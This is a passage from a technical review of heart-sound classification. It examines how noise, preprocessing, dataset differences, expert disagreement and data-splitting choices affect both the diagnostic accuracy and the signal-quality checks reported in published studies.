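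The order of rescaling and segmentation determines how much of a recording a noise affects. Nogueira and colleagues rescaled each whole recording before cutting it into segments, so one knock at the start would lower the amplitude of every segment. Shariat Panah and colleagues cut first and rescaled afterwards, so a knock would affect only the segment that contains it.

Dividing a recording by its standard deviation, a measure of the waveform's typical size, is less sensitive to a single spike than dividing by its peak. In a ten-second recording where S1 peaks at 1 and the standard deviation is 0.2, a 50-millisecond knock with a peak of 10 and a root-mean-square size of 5 raises the standard deviation to about 0.41. The knock therefore shrinks the normalized heart sounds to about half their size, whereas dividing by the peak would shrink them to a tenth.

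Removing the spike first is better, as the developers did in *PCG Classification Using Multidomain Features and SVM Classifier*. *Cross-Domain Transfer Learning for PCG Diagnosis Algorithm* describes a common procedure. The software divides the recording into 500-millisecond windows and finds the largest value in each. If any of these peaks is more than three times their median, the software sets the waveform around the largest peak to zero, out to the nearest zero crossing on each side, and repeats the test. This easily catches a knock ten times as loud as S1 but misses a rub only twice as loud. Rubbing that fills more than half the windows also raises the median, so the test may miss it.

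In *The Vote Hides the Failure*, Ladislaus, Olatunji and Buol (2026) first designed a noise test that replaced 1% of the samples with spikes as large as the full range of the recording, and accuracy collapsed. They attributed this to the size of the spikes and reduced them to three times the local standard deviation. Their later results therefore do not show the effect of larger spikes, such as those from a very hard knock.

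### Recordings unlike the training data

A noisy recording can also mislead a classifier trained on recordings from quieter places. In the learnable-filterbank study, researchers computed 6,373 standard audio measurements for each recording in the PhysioNet 2016 training data and a Chinese hospital collection. From these alone, a simple decision tree identified the recording device with 95.1% accuracy. When the researchers plotted the measurements, the recordings grouped by stethoscope, not by whether the heart was normal or abnormal.

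One Chinese laboratory supplied 72% of the normal recordings, while most of the abnormal ones came from hospitals or home visits. A classifier that has learned to recognise the laboratory's recordings may therefore flag a healthy person because they were recorded in a busy clinic.

*A Robust and Efficient Workflow for Heart Valve Disease Detection* compares noise across heart-sound collections using the ratio of energy between 20 and 700 Hz to energy outside that band. The average ratio was about 707 in a clean collection on GitHub, 25 in the PhysioNet 2016 data, and 2 in the PhysioNet recordings marked "unsure". The ratio misses noise inside the band, so it probably understates how much the recordings given to a classifier differ in noise.

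A fixed threshold can work poorly on recordings that differ from the training data, even when the model still ranks people fairly well. Jabbar, Grooby and colleagues (2025), in *Congenital Heart Disease Classification Using Phonocardiograms*, trained a network on children and tested it on 300 PhysioNet 2016 recordings, mostly from adults. The AUROC was 0.893 and specificity was 98.6%, but sensitivity was only 55.6%, compared with 92.7% on children from the main dataset. Many abnormal recordings evidently scored below a threshold that suited the children. Differences in age, disease and equipment contributed to this drop as well as noise, and the test cannot separate their effects.

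### The 2022 experiment

To measure the effect of noise alone, a researcher has to add it to clean recordings. Shariat Panah, Hines and McKeever did this with 16 recordings, eight normal and eight abnormal, from public datasets and YouTube. The abnormal ones included cases of narrowed valves, leaking valves and extra heart sounds. The researchers mixed each recording with 21 kinds of noise at ten SNR levels from −10 to 40 dB, which made 3,360 mixtures. They trained the models on mixtures from eight of the recordings and tested them on mixtures from the other eight.

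They compared two types of classifier, a support vector machine (SVM) and a convolutional neural network (CNN). The SVM, which draws a boundary between two groups of examples, received each recording's average spectrum, which does not show when a sound occurred. The CNN, already trained on the PhysioNet 2016 collection, received the full spectrogram. Each type used either an ordinary spectrogram with a logarithmic loudness scale ("Log") or one whose frequency bands roughly follow human hearing ("Mel").

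| Model | Overall accuracy | Normal recordings correct | Abnormal recordings correct | Accuracy with the worst noise | Accuracy with the best noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-SVM | 70.9% | 67.9% | 73.9% | 53.8% | 85.0% |
| Mel-SVM | 72.2% | 68.8% | 75.6% | 56.3% | 92.5% |
| Log-CNN | 76.0% | 89.4% | 62.6% | 65.7% | 81.4% |
| Mel-CNN | 82.7% | 82.3% | 83.1% | 72.9% | 92.9% |

Half of the test mixtures were abnormal, so guessing would score 50%. With the worst noises, the two SVMs scored little better than that. Television and dishwasher noise hurt them most, while white and pink noise (steady hisses) hurt the CNNs most. The CNNs' scores varied less from noise to noise, perhaps because they kept the timing information that the SVMs lost.

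All four models did worse with continuous noise than with brief noise, as the clinicians in the team's earlier listening survey had. The models also did worse with room noise and artificial hisses than with movement or body sounds. Accuracy rose with the SNR, but for the Mel-SVM and Log-CNN it levelled off at about 20 dB.

Both CNNs scored over 80% on recordings longer than ten seconds and below 50% on clips of 2.5 to 3 seconds. This is weak evidence for a minimum recording length, because the short clips came from only two source recordings, one normal and one with a prolapsed mitral valve. A model that gave both the same answer regardless of noise would score exactly 50%. The researchers also padded each clip with silence to five seconds, and the training set contained no short recordings. The CNNs may have failed because of the silence or because those two hearts were hard to classify.

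The small number of recordings limits the other results too. Each noise type had 80 test mixtures, all made from the same eight hearts, so a model that misjudged one heart could misclassify up to ten mixtures for each noise type. The ranking of noises is therefore more reliable where all four models agree, as they do on continuous noise, than where they differ. The researchers also left out segmentation, so the results don't show how often noise would have caused S1 and S2 to be swapped.

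Average accuracy was highest with sensor movement among the 21 noises, but this doesn't show that rubbing is harmless in practice. The researchers recorded movement noise from the body with a phone and added it to the heart sound by computer, which left the heart sound intact. When a real sensor slides, it may also lift off the skin or end up in the wrong place, which weakens the heart sound.

### Newer models with added noise

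Models tested in 2026 still lose accuracy as noise increases, but how much they lose varies greatly. In *HSD-Net*, Hua, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained a network on the PhysioNet 2016 recordings and added noise from a public sound library to the test recordings only. Accuracy fell from 96.3% with no added noise to 94.9% at 20 dB, 92.8% at 10 dB and 90.4% at 5 dB. The error rate at 5 dB was about two and a half times the rate with no added noise.

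Sensitivity fell by seven percentage points and specificity by five. The paper lists 665 normal and 2,575 abnormal recordings, the reverse of the real counts, so sensitivity and specificity may also be swapped. Either way, noise increased both missed disease and false alarms. The original recordings already contained noise, so the stated SNRs understate the total noise. Because the researchers divided the data by recording instead of by person, recordings from the same person could appear in both training and testing, which would make all the accuracies too high.

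Noise harms other models more. *SSC-UNet* (2026) cites a heart-sound model that Maity and colleagues adapted from YAMNet, a network for recognising everyday sounds. In hospital noise at 0 dB, the model's sensitivity, the share of abnormal recordings it detects, fell from 99.6% to 84.3%.

Ladislaus and colleagues found the widest gap between two models. They rebuilt two murmur detectors from PhysioNet's 2022 competition and tested them on recordings from 942 people in the CirCor collection. One was HMS-Net, a convolutional network, and the other was a BiLSTM, a network that processes a sound both forwards and backwards in time. With white noise at 0 dB and a majority vote across each person's results, HMS-Net was right for 21% of people and the BiLSTM for 81%.

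Since 74% of the people had no murmur, a program that always answered "no murmur" would be 74% accurate. The BiLSTM could therefore score 81% and still miss many murmurs. HMS-Net's 21% is close to the 19% it would score by finding a murmur in everyone. This suggests many false alarms, although the paper does not break down the answers at each noise level.

Much of the gap may come from the processing before the networks. The BiLSTM's filtering and rescaling raised the SNR by 5 to 12 dB, while HMS-Net's lowered it by 4 to 9 dB. At a stated 0 dB, the two networks could therefore have received sound with SNRs 9 to 21 dB apart. Ladislaus and colleagues credit the better result to the whole pipeline, not the network. Developers testing a classifier with added noise should add it to the raw recording, as they did, because adding it after filtering would miss this effect.

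They also tried the common remedy of training the networks on noisy recordings. When they tested HMS-Net with mild spikes, a type of noise not included in its training, it recognised 83% of people with murmurs, up from 74%. But it cleared only 63% of people without one, down from 77%, so a screening programme would refer more people who have no murmur. Accuracy fell by 8.3 percentage points. The competition's official score hardly changed, because it counts a person with a murmur five times as heavily as one without.

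None of these tests repeats the comparison of steady and brief noise. The spikes in the CirCor experiment were scattered throughout each recording, so they provide little evidence of how a single slammed door would affect detection.

### Recordings that were noisy from the start

Real noise harms newer models too. Jabbar and colleagues collected 3,435 recordings from 751 people, nearly all children, at two hospitals in Bangladesh and trained a network to detect congenital heart disease. The diagnoses came from echocardiography and other examinations. They tested the network separately on recordings that cardiologists had judged unsatisfactory or very noisy.

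The network had a sensitivity of 92.7%, a specificity of 96.3% and an AUROC of 0.981 on recordings of satisfactory quality, compared with 79.7%, 81.5% and 0.877 on noisy ones. Noise nearly tripled the share of diseased children it missed and increased the share of healthy children it wrongly flagged fivefold. If 10 of every 1,000 screened children had congenital heart disease, the network would find about nine of them and wrongly flag 37 healthy children using satisfactory recordings. With similarly noisy recordings, it would find about eight and wrongly flag 183.

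The network was still right about 80% of the time on recordings that cardiologists could not use for diagnosis. Jabbar and colleagues conclude that it surpassed human perception, and it may have picked up heart sounds that the cardiologists could not hear. But most of the children at one of the two hospitals were there for treatment of heart disease, so the network could also have learned to recognise that hospital's background noise. A test at a new hospital, with sick and healthy children recorded in the same rooms, would help distinguish between these explanations.

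Nogueira and colleagues tested the effect of having software avoid the worst parts of a recording. Stethoscope movement often spoiled the beginning, middle or end of their CirCor recordings, even after filtering. For each of 735 people, their network used one three-second segment from each of the four chest positions. They compared software that chose each segment at random with software that grouped similar segments and chose the one nearest the centre of the largest group.

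The average of sensitivity and specificity rose from 92.8% with random segments to 96.5% with typical ones. Nearly all the gain was in sensitivity, which rose from 87.3% to 95.5%, while specificity stayed at about 98%. The network's errors on random segments were therefore mostly missed disease rather than false alarms. Choosing typical segments works only if most of the recording is clean. If a dishwasher ran throughout, the most typical segment would contain its noise.

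Noise can also do harm during training, because a network that receives many noisy recordings labelled "diseased" may learn to associate the noise with disease. Marocchi, Fynn and Rong (2026), in *Noise-Robust Contrastive Learning with an MFCC-Conformer For Coronary Artery Disease Detection*, used extra microphones to find segments with a lot of changing noise and discarded them before training. Accuracy on 297 people was 78.4%, an improvement of 4.1% over training on all the segments.

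## Deciding what counts as a usable recording

Before anyone can build or judge a quality check, someone has to decide which recordings it should reject. Researchers have used three definitions of a usable recording: experts say they could interpret it, a measurement taken from it is accurate enough, or the diagnostic model gives the right answer for it. The same recording can pass under one definition and fail under another, so the choice affects how many people a screening programme turns away.

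### Experts say they could interpret it

Grading by ear requires no echocardiogram, and it suits a system in which a doctor later listens to the recordings the software flags. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Signal Quality Assessment for Heart Sound Signal by Novel Features*, graded 7,893 recordings this way to train a quality classifier. The recordings came from four collections, including PhysioNet 2016 and the team's own recordings from a hospital in Dalian, China. A physician and two senior researchers listened through headphones in a quiet place, looked at the waveform, and gave each recording a grade from 1 to 5.

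| Grade | What the annotators could hear | All recordings | PhysioNet 2016 | Dalian hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very bad | No heart sounds, only noise or a hum | 319 | 196 | 71 |
| 2, bad | Mostly noise, with some heart sounds | 2,187 | 471 | 1,557 |
| 3, borderline | Very weak heart sounds with a recognisable rhythm, hard to interpret | 1,880 | 659 | 948 |
| 4, good | Clear, interpretable heart sounds with some noise | 1,950 | 948 | 801 |
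| 5, excellent | Almost no noise, interpretable with confidence | 1,557 | 878 | 498 |

Tang and colleagues counted the lowest three grades as unacceptable, which rejects 4,386 recordings, or 56%. Accepting the borderline recordings would cut the rejected share to 32%. Rejecting them makes sense for diagnosis, since the annotators found them hard to interpret, but an app that only counts heartbeats could use most of them.

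The 56% also depends heavily on one hospital. The Dalian recordings make up almost half the total but come from only 76 patients, and two-thirds of these recordings fall in the lowest three grades, compared with 42% of the PhysioNet recordings.

The team averaged the three annotators' grades for each recording and rounded the result. A recording graded 3, 3 and 5 therefore gets a 4 and passes, although two annotators called it borderline, while a recording graded 2, 4 and 4 gets a 3 and fails, although two called it good. The grade descriptions mention only heart sounds and rhythm, so a recording with a clear S1 and S2 can earn a 4 even if noise covers a faint murmur.

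### How far experts agree

Springer, Brennan and colleagues compared recordings from an iPhone 3G and a Littmann 3200 stethoscope in *Signal quality classification of mobile phone-recorded phonocardiogram signals* (2014), and gave a fuller account in *Automated signal quality assessment of mobile phone-recorded heart sound signals* (2016). Non-experts used the two devices to make 60-second recordings of 151 adults referred to a cardiac clinic with various conditions. Five experts graded the recordings, and the team averaged their votes. Only a third of the phone recordings were good enough to analyse.

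The experts often disagreed. The team measured their agreement with a version of kappa, a statistic that discounts the agreement that would occur by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the share of recordings on which two raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random while keeping their own proportions of each label. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

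In *Lung Auscultation Using the Smartphone*, two annotators agreed on 93% of 1,060 lung recordings and judged about 73% of them good. If each had called 73% of recordings good at random, they would have agreed on 0.73² + 0.27², or about 61%. Correcting for this chance agreement gives a kappa of (0.93 − 0.61) / (1 − 0.61), or 0.82, which matches the published value.

Springer and colleagues' five experts had a kappa of 0.54 on the phone recordings but only 0.24 on the stethoscope recordings, even though the stethoscope is the better instrument. One possible reason is that kappa falls when nearly all recordings deserve the same label. If the two lung annotators had each called 95% of recordings good and still agreed on 93%, kappa would have been only 0.26. The low kappa for the stethoscope could therefore mean that most of its recordings were good, and doesn't prove that experts found them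 harder to judge.

Disagreement among experts limits the accuracy a classifier can be shown to reach, because classifiers are scored against the experts' labels. In a simple model, half the recordings are truly good, and each expert judges correctly 75% of the time, independently of the others. Two experts then agree on 62.5% of recordings, which gives a kappa of 0.25, close to the stethoscope figure. The majority verdict of five such experts is right about 90% of the time. A perfect classifier would therefore score only about 90% against that verdict, and one that scored higher would have learned some of the panel's errors. If each expert were right 87% of the time, kappa would be about 0.55, close to the phone figure, and a perfect classifier would score about 98%.

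Springer and colleagues' 2016 classifier agreed with the panel on 82.2% of phone recordings and 86.5% of stethoscope recordings. Under the simple model, the stethoscope result is already near the maximum, while the phone result could still improve. Real experts probably do worse than the model assumes, because faint recordings are hard for all of them and tend to lead them to the same mistake.

Two-thirds of the phone recordings were unusable, so software that rejected every one would be about 67% accurate on a test set with the same mix. The 82.2% should also be compared with that baseline. The 2014 classifier, which used ten measurements of each recording instead of nine and a different statistical method, was more accurate on phone recordings (87.0%) than on stethoscope recordings (76.4%), the reverse of the other study's result. With labels this uncertain, neither study shows which device's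 recordings are easier to check.

Other panels have agreed no better. In *Real-Time Multi-Level Neonatal Heart and Lung Sound Quality Assessment for Telehealth Applications* (2021), three clinicians and four engineers graded recordings of newborns on a scale of 1 to 5, with five grades for each recording. Kappa was 0.37 for heart sounds, even after the team had narrowed 414 recordings down to 329. Some of this disagreement matters little, since kappa in its basic form counts a 4 against a 5 as a complete disagreement, just like a 1 against a 5. Tang and colleagues' annotators mostly agreed on which recordings were unacceptable but often differed between good and excellent. Their classifier was 96% correct on unacceptable recordings but only 73% on each of the other two groups, which Tang's team attributes mainly to those differences.

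### Asking experts a narrower question

Experts may agree more about a patient's heart than about the quality of the recording. In *Interpretation of Heart and Lungs Sounds Acquired via Remote, Digital Auscultation* (Magor, Berkov and colleagues, 2023), seven internal medicine specialists listened to heart recordings from 70 patients receiving hospital care at home. Trained nurses had made the recordings at the aortic position with a digital stethoscope. Agreement between the specialists (kappa) was 0.20 on technical quality and 0.47 on whether there was a murmur.

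A developer could ask several experts, separately, whether they hear a murmur, rather than whether the recording is good, and count the recording as usable for detecting murmurs if their answers agree. However, noise can cover a murmur so that all the experts miss it, and the developer would then accept a bad recording because they agreed.

The CirCor collection has a label of this kind. *A Method for Detecting Murmurous Heart Sounds based on Self-similar Properties* (2023) reports that poor sound made it impossible to tell whether 119 of the 1,568 participants (7.6%) had a murmur. This is far below the 56% that Tang and colleagues rejected, but the two figures count different things. One trained operator made all the CirCor recordings, most participants had several, and a murmur heard clearly at one position is enough to show that the participant has one. Noise may also have hidden murmurs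 in some participants labelled "no murmur", so 7.6% may be too low.

The share of phone recordings that researchers call usable varies for similar reasons. Springer and colleagues found a third usable when non-experts held the phone. In the Korean pilot, where researchers held it, Kang and colleagues found 65% interpretable after noise reduction. About 80% of Echoes app users eventually made a good recording, but Luo and colleagues judged quality by looking at the waveform, so a murmur too faint to see would not have affected their verdict. These figures don't show that phones improved, because the phones, the people holding them and the definitions of usable all differed.

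Usability also depends on length. Most clinicians in Shariat Panah and colleagues' survey wanted at least six heartbeats, but the survey did not test whether their diagnoses got worse with fewer. *Diffusion-Based Heart Sound Generation* (2026) also suggests that length matters. Clinicians in that study had little confidence in judging whether four-second clips were abnormal, even though they could replay them. A clip that short holds about five beats at a resting heart rate and may miss a murmur that comes and goes.

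Tang and colleagues excluded recordings shorter than six seconds, which removed 405 of the 859 in the Pascal collection. But six seconds captures ten beats from a child with a heart rate of 102 beats a minute and only five from an adult with a rate of 50. A check that counts clean beats is fairer to people with slow heart rates, including many of the older adults that valve screening is meant for.

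### A measurement is accurate enough

Some devices measure the heart without diagnosing anything. For these, a developer can add increasing amounts of noise to a good recording and set the noise limit at the point where the measurement error becomes too large. The required accuracy then determines the limit, so no panel has to vote on it.

Giordano, Rosati and Knaflitz (2021), in *Automated Assessment of the Quality of Phonocardographic Recordings through Signal-to-Noise Ratio*, tested how much noise a recording can contain before it distorts measurements of heart valve timing. In heart failure, the valves tend to close later after the electrical signal that starts each beat, so a home device could monitor this delay for increases. The team recorded 25 healthy volunteers in a laboratory for ten minutes each, along with an electrocardiogram (a recording of the heart's electrical activity).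 They then added white noise in steps of about 0.1 dB and re-measured the delay for each of the four valves. They repeated this ten times per person to find the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) at which the delay had shifted by more than 1 millisecond.

In the worst case among the volunteers, keeping errors below 1 millisecond required an SNR of 12 dB for the mitral and aortic valves, 13 dB for the pulmonary valve and 14 dB for the tricuspid valve. An SNR of at least 14 dB for both S1 and S2 therefore met this limit for all four valves. If an error of 10% was acceptable, 10 dB was enough.

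The stricter limit would exclude many recordings. Only 10 of the 25 volunteers, all healthy and recorded in a laboratory, had 14 dB or more for both sounds before the team added any noise. Eighteen had at least 10 dB. But the looser limit allows very different errors for different valves, since 10% of the typical delay is about 4 milliseconds for the mitral valve and about 37 milliseconds for the aortic valve.

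To check the limits on other people, the team used normal recordings from one part of the PhysioNet 2016 collection, made in uncontrolled surroundings. They kept the 42 that had a good enough electrocardiogram and started above 14 dB. At the limits derived from the volunteers, errors stayed within the chosen tolerance in more than 90% of these recordings.

### Why 14 dB does not carry over to murmurs

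Giordano and colleagues calculate SNR separately for S1 and S2, with a formula that differs from the ratio of average powers given earlier:

$$\text{SNR} = 20 \log_{10}\left(\frac{A}{4\sigma}\right)$$

A is the height of the heart sound from its lowest point to its highest, and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. About 95% of the noise falls within a band 4σ wide. At 14 dB, A is five times the width of that band, or 20σ.

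This formula does not include murmurs. When S1 is at 14 dB, a murmur with a tenth of S1's amplitude is 2σ tall, which is half the height of the noise band. The same formula gives the murmur an SNR of −6 dB. S1 timing would be accurate to a millisecond in such a recording, but a listener might not hear the murmur.

The volunteers' ten-minute recordings were much longer than a screening recording, and averaging the delay over hundreds of beats cancels much of the noise. The added noise was steady, unlike the noise from a rubbing sensor or a conversation. None of the volunteers had heart disease, so the experiment could not test murmurs.

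Applying the formula to patients could even reject recordings from the people a screening programme is looking for. Giordano and colleagues measure the noise between 70% and 85% of the way through each beat, when a healthy heart is silent. The murmur of mitral stenosis can fall in that interval. The software would count it as noise, which would lower the SNR and perhaps prompt another recording with the same murmur. The team argues that SNR means the same thing in healthy and ill people, but that is true only if the interval is silent in both.

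### The diagnostic model gets it right

Screening is meant to find disease, so the most direct test of whether a recording is usable is whether the software reaches the correct diagnosis from it. This test can keep recordings that experts would discard. Jabbar and colleagues' network was still right about 80% of the time on a set of noisy recordings, all of which a check trained on cardiologists' opinions would have rejected.

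For a single recording, though, a correct answer may be luck. In a population where 8.2% of people have valve disease, software that answered "normal" to silence would be right 92% of the time, so labelling recordings by whether the answer was correct would mark 92% of blank recordings as usable. If a diseased valve makes no murmur, the software gets it wrong however clean the recording is, and the recording would be labelled unusable. A check trained on such labels would learn to reject patients whose disease is hard to detect along with bad recordings.

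Developers can reduce the effect of chance by judging recordings in groups with similar noise, or by recording the same person twice and checking whether the model's answer changes. Either way, the result applies only to the model tested. The same noise affected Ladislaus and colleagues' two murmur detectors so differently that replacing one with the other would require a new cutoff for usable recordings.

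Whether a recording is usable also depends on what it will be used to measure. Heart rate depends on the loudest sounds in each beat, valve timing on the exact shape of S1 and S2, and murmur detection on the quiet intervals between them. *Instant Preliminary Cardiac Analysis from Smartphone Auscultation*, which describes an app for dogs, reports that 98 of 114 short phone recordings were considered good enough to show the owner a heart rate, although the murmur detector could not be properly evaluated on phone recordings. When a recording is good enough only for heart rate, an app can report the rate and withhold the murmur result.

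Even for murmurs, how clean a recording must be can depend on the result. If a harsh murmur is audible over clinic noise, the recording is good enough to justify a referral. The same noise could hide a faint murmur in another patient, so a recording in which the software finds nothing needs to be cleaner before anyone relies on that result.

The "unsure" answer in the 2016 PhysioNet competition combined expert judgement with model performance (Clifford et al., 2017). The organisers had marked about 9% of the training recordings as too noisy. Tang and colleagues' annotators later put 21% of the same recordings in the lowest two grades and 42% in the lowest three, so the share of bad recordings in this collection depends heavily on who decides what counts as bad.

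The noisy recordings kept their diagnoses because "abnormal" described the patient, not the recording. On these recordings, the competition's score gave credit for either "unsure" or the right diagnosis. On clean recordings, "unsure" counted as an error. Software that could detect disease through the noise lost no points by giving a diagnosis, and software that could not was better off asking for a new recording.

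Later researchers have often dropped this third answer. Shariat Panah and colleagues, for example, removed the "unsure" recordings before training their networks on the collection, which is reasonable for an experiment that adds its own noise. When developers of a screening tool remove them from their test data, the accuracy they report applies only if someone has already removed the bad recordings.

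## Computing quality from the sound itself

An expert panel can't grade every new recording, so a quality check has to predict the panel's grade from the waveform. Tang and colleagues trained a classifier to do this from ten numerical features calculated from each recording. Their method doesn't require segmentation, which helps because S1 and S2 are hardest to find in the recordings that should be rejected.

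The four source collections had sampling rates between 2,000 and 44,100 measurements a second. The software converts every recording to 1,000 a second, which preserves frequencies up to 500 Hz and therefore S1, S2 and most murmurs. It applies a 2 Hz high-pass filter to remove drift, the slow wandering of the baseline, then standardises the recording by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation.

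### Kurtosis and frequency bands

Kurtosis measures how much of a signal's power comes from rare, large values:

$$\text{kurtosis} = \frac{E[x^4]}{\left(E[x^2]\right)^2}$$

Kurtosis is E[x⁴], where x is the standardised waveform and E is the average over all its samples. Noise whose values follow a bell curve has a kurtosis of 3. A clean heart recording has a higher kurtosis because it is mostly quiet with short bursts. If S1 and S2 fill a fifth of each beat, with silence in between, and the values within the bursts follow a bell curve, the kurtosis is 15. Adding bell-curve noise of equal power lowers it to 6.

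Quiet background noise roughly follows a bell curve. Giordano and colleagues tested the silent part of more than 16,000 heartbeats from their laboratory volunteers and found noise consistent with a bell curve in 84% of them. Knocks do not follow a bell curve. A 50-millisecond knock that is 25 times larger than the rest of a ten-second recording pushes the kurtosis above 300, so the recording is rated excellent by this measure.

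The next three features are shares of the recording's power in different frequency bands. For the low band, the formula is:

$$r_{\text{low}} = \frac{\sum_{f=24}^{144} P(f)}{\sum_{f=0}^{500} P(f)}$$

P(f) is the power at frequency f, which the software estimates by averaging the spectra of up to eight overlapping sections of the recording. The middle band runs from 144 to 200 Hz and the high band from 200 to 500 Hz. A normal heart has most of its power in the low band. Hiss spread evenly from 0 to 500 Hz has 24% of its power in the low band and 60% in the high band. Breathing noise spread evenly from 100 to 500 Hz has 75% of its power in the high band.

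These ratios are misleading when noise falls in the low band or sound from the heart falls in the high band. Mains hum at 50 Hz makes a recording look cleaner, and a murmur at 300 Hz raises the high-band share just as hiss does. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that energy in the high band may come from either noise or murmurs.

### The envelope and its repeating pattern

The rhythm of the heart is easier to see in the envelope, a curve that follows the loudness of the sound. Tang and colleagues take a 30-millisecond slice of the recording, measure the strength of each frequency in it, and average those strengths:

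$$e(m) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k} |X(m,k)|$$

X(m,k) is the strength of frequency k in the slice at time m, and N is the number of frequencies. The slice moves along one sample at a time. Two features describe this curve directly. Its standard deviation is large when the peaks are tall and the gaps between them are low. Its sample entropy is low when similar stretches of the curve continue in the same way, and high when the curve is unpredictable.

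The software then compares the envelope with a delayed copy of itself, as Yuenyong and colleagues did to find the length of a beat. The match at each delay l is the autocorrelation:

$$r(l) = \frac{\sum_m e(m)\,e(m-l)}{\sum_m e(m)^2}$$

When the delay equals one heartbeat, the peaks line up and r rises. The feature is the highest value of r for delays between 0.3 and 2 seconds, which correspond to 200 and 30 beats a minute.

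Suppose the envelope, after the software subtracts its mean, consists of a pattern that repeats exactly every 0.8 seconds (75 beats a minute) plus noise that is independent from one moment to the next. The pattern has variance s and the noise has variance n. At a delay of 0.8 seconds, the pattern multiplied by its copy averages s, and the products involving noise average zero. At zero delay the average is s + n. The peak is therefore:

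$$r(0.8\ \text{s}) = \frac{s}{s+n}$$

It is 0.5 when the pattern and the noise have equal variance, and 0.25 when the noise has three times the variance of the pattern.

This calculation also shows how little the feature reveals about murmurs. Suppose S1 and S2 have an envelope height of 1 and fill a fifth of each beat, so that s is 0.16. Noise whose envelope varies by about 0.1 would hide a murmur a tenth as high as S1 and S2, but it makes n only about 0.01, so the peak is still 0.94. Because n measures changes in the noise's loudness and not its power, a steady hum adds almost nothing to it.

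Subtracting the mean is essential. Tang and colleagues omit it from their printed formula, and a developer who followed that formula literally would get a much weaker feature. An envelope is never negative, so its mean contributes to every product. For an envelope with a mean of 2 and a variance of 2, if half the variance repeats with the heartbeat, the peak is 0.5 with the subtraction and 0.83 without it. If none of the variance repeats, the peak is 0 with the subtraction and 0.67 without it. A recording of nothing but steady hum has a nearly flat envelope, so without the subtraction it scores close to a perfect 1.

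Short recordings also lower the peak, because a delay of one heartbeat leaves a smaller share of the copy overlapping the original. In a six-second recording, the shortest that Tang and colleagues accepted, the peak drops by 20% at 50 beats a minute and by 13% at 75. Dividing by the length of the overlap corrects this.

Two more features, the kurtosis and sample entropy of the autocorrelation curve, describe the curve's overall shape. A clean recording gives a curve with sharp, evenly spaced peaks.

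### The degree of periodicity

The tenth feature looks for repetition in the sound itself instead of its envelope. The software multiplies the recording by a delayed copy of itself and measures how strongly the product rises and falls α times a second. It does this for many delays, converts the results into a spectrum S(α, f), and adds up the spectrum's size over all frequencies:

$$\gamma(\alpha) = \int |S(\alpha, f)|\,df \qquad\qquad d = \frac{\max \gamma(\alpha)}{\text{median}\ \gamma(\alpha)}$$

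The rate α is called the cycle frequency. For a heart beating 75 times a minute, γ has a tall spike at 1.25 cycles a second. The degree of periodicity, d, is the maximum of the curve divided by its median, so a maximum of 12 and a median of 2 give a d of 6. Random noise produces no dominant spike, so its d is much lower. The search for the maximum has to exclude α = 0, where γ is the recording's total power and is large however noisy the recording is.

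Neither periodicity measure requires knowing the heart rate in advance, but both respond to anything that repeats at a plausible heart rate, including footsteps. The natural variation between heartbeats blurs the spike even in a clean recording, and an irregular rhythm blurs it much more, which can lead to a false rejection.

### What the ten features achieved

Finally, a support vector machine classifies the recording as acceptable or unacceptable. It treats the ten numbers as the coordinates of a point and finds the boundary that separates the two classes with the widest margin.

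To see which features mattered, Tang and colleagues started with the best single feature and repeatedly added whichever one improved the result most. Rejecting every recording would give about 56% accuracy on their data.

| Step | Feature added | Accuracy with all features so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Degree of periodicity | 73.1% |
| 2 | Peak of the autocorrelation | 84.7% |
| 3 | High-band share of power | 89.8% |
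| 4 | Standard deviation of the envelope | 91.0% |
| 5 | Middle-band share of power | 92.1% |
| 6 | Kurtosis of the autocorrelation | 92.5% |
| 7 | Sample entropy of the autocorrelation | 93.0% |
| 8 | Low-band share of power | 93.4% |
| 9 | Kurtosis of the recording | 93.7% |
| 10 | Sample entropy of the envelope | 94.0% |

A feature that comes late in this table may still be useful alone. The low-band share comes eighth partly because the other two shares nearly determine it, since any power outside the middle and high bands must be in the low band or below 24 Hz. Kurtosis may come ninth because both spikes and clean heartbeats raise it.

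The team also varied how much of the data they used for training, repeating each random split 100 times. Accuracy was 90.5% when they trained on 10% of the recordings and 94.3% when they trained on 90%. With 90% used for training, the classifier wrongly accepted 3.9% of the unacceptable recordings and wrongly rejected 7.8% of the acceptable ones. The same type of classifier scored between 81% and 87% when they trained it on features from three earlier methods, including the one by Springer's team.

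### The same patients in training and testing

Tang and colleagues took the classifier's high score after training on only 10% of the data as proof that it generalises well. Their random splits can't support that conclusion because, like Hua and colleagues, they divided the data by recording and not by person. The 76 Dalian patients who supplied nearly half of the recordings had an average of 51 each. Even the 10% training set would contain about five recordings from a typical Dalian patient, and fewer than one such patient in 200 would be missing from it. Almost every Dalian recording in the test set therefore came from a patient who also had recordings in the training data, probably made in the same hospital room.

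Splitting by recording can greatly inflate results in related fields. *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning* (2026) tested software that detects Parkinson's disease from voice recordings and found an AUROC of 0.892 when the data were split by recording, but 0.693 when they were split by person. In *DeepArrhythmia* (2026), splitting heartbeats at random raised the share of one abnormal type that a network detected in electrocardiograms from 9.7% to 90.0%. The effect on a quality check is probably smaller, because the quality of one person's recordings can vary. Their diagnosis is the same in every recording, so software that recognises the person gets it right each time.

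A test on newborns gives some idea of how large the drop is. *Real-Time Multi-Level Neonatal Heart and Lung Sound Quality Assessment for Telehealth Applications* used software to grade heart sounds from 1 to 5 and tested it only on babies who were not in the training data. The software gave the exact grade 55% of the time. If grades 4 and 5 count as acceptable, as they did for Tang and colleagues, the published results work out to 87.5% accuracy, compared with 67% for rejecting every recording. The software rejected 93% of the unacceptable recordings but also 24% of the acceptable ones, three times the false rejection rate in Tang's largest training split. The comparison is rough because newborns are harder to record and the study had only 329 graded recordings after the most disputed ones were removed.

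The classifier could also have gained from recognising which of the four collections a recording came from, because the share of unacceptable recordings differed between them. Guessing the more common verdict for each collection would be right 63% of the time, only seven points better than rejecting everything, so recognising the collection can't explain most of the classifier's success. A check that rejected recordings by source could still do harm, because it would reject sick and healthy people at different rates. According to *Strong Fused Performance Can Mask Branch Collapse in a Dual-View Heart-Sound Classifier* (2026), knowing only which part of the PhysioNet 2016 collection a recording came from predicts its normal or abnormal label with an AUROC of 0.787.

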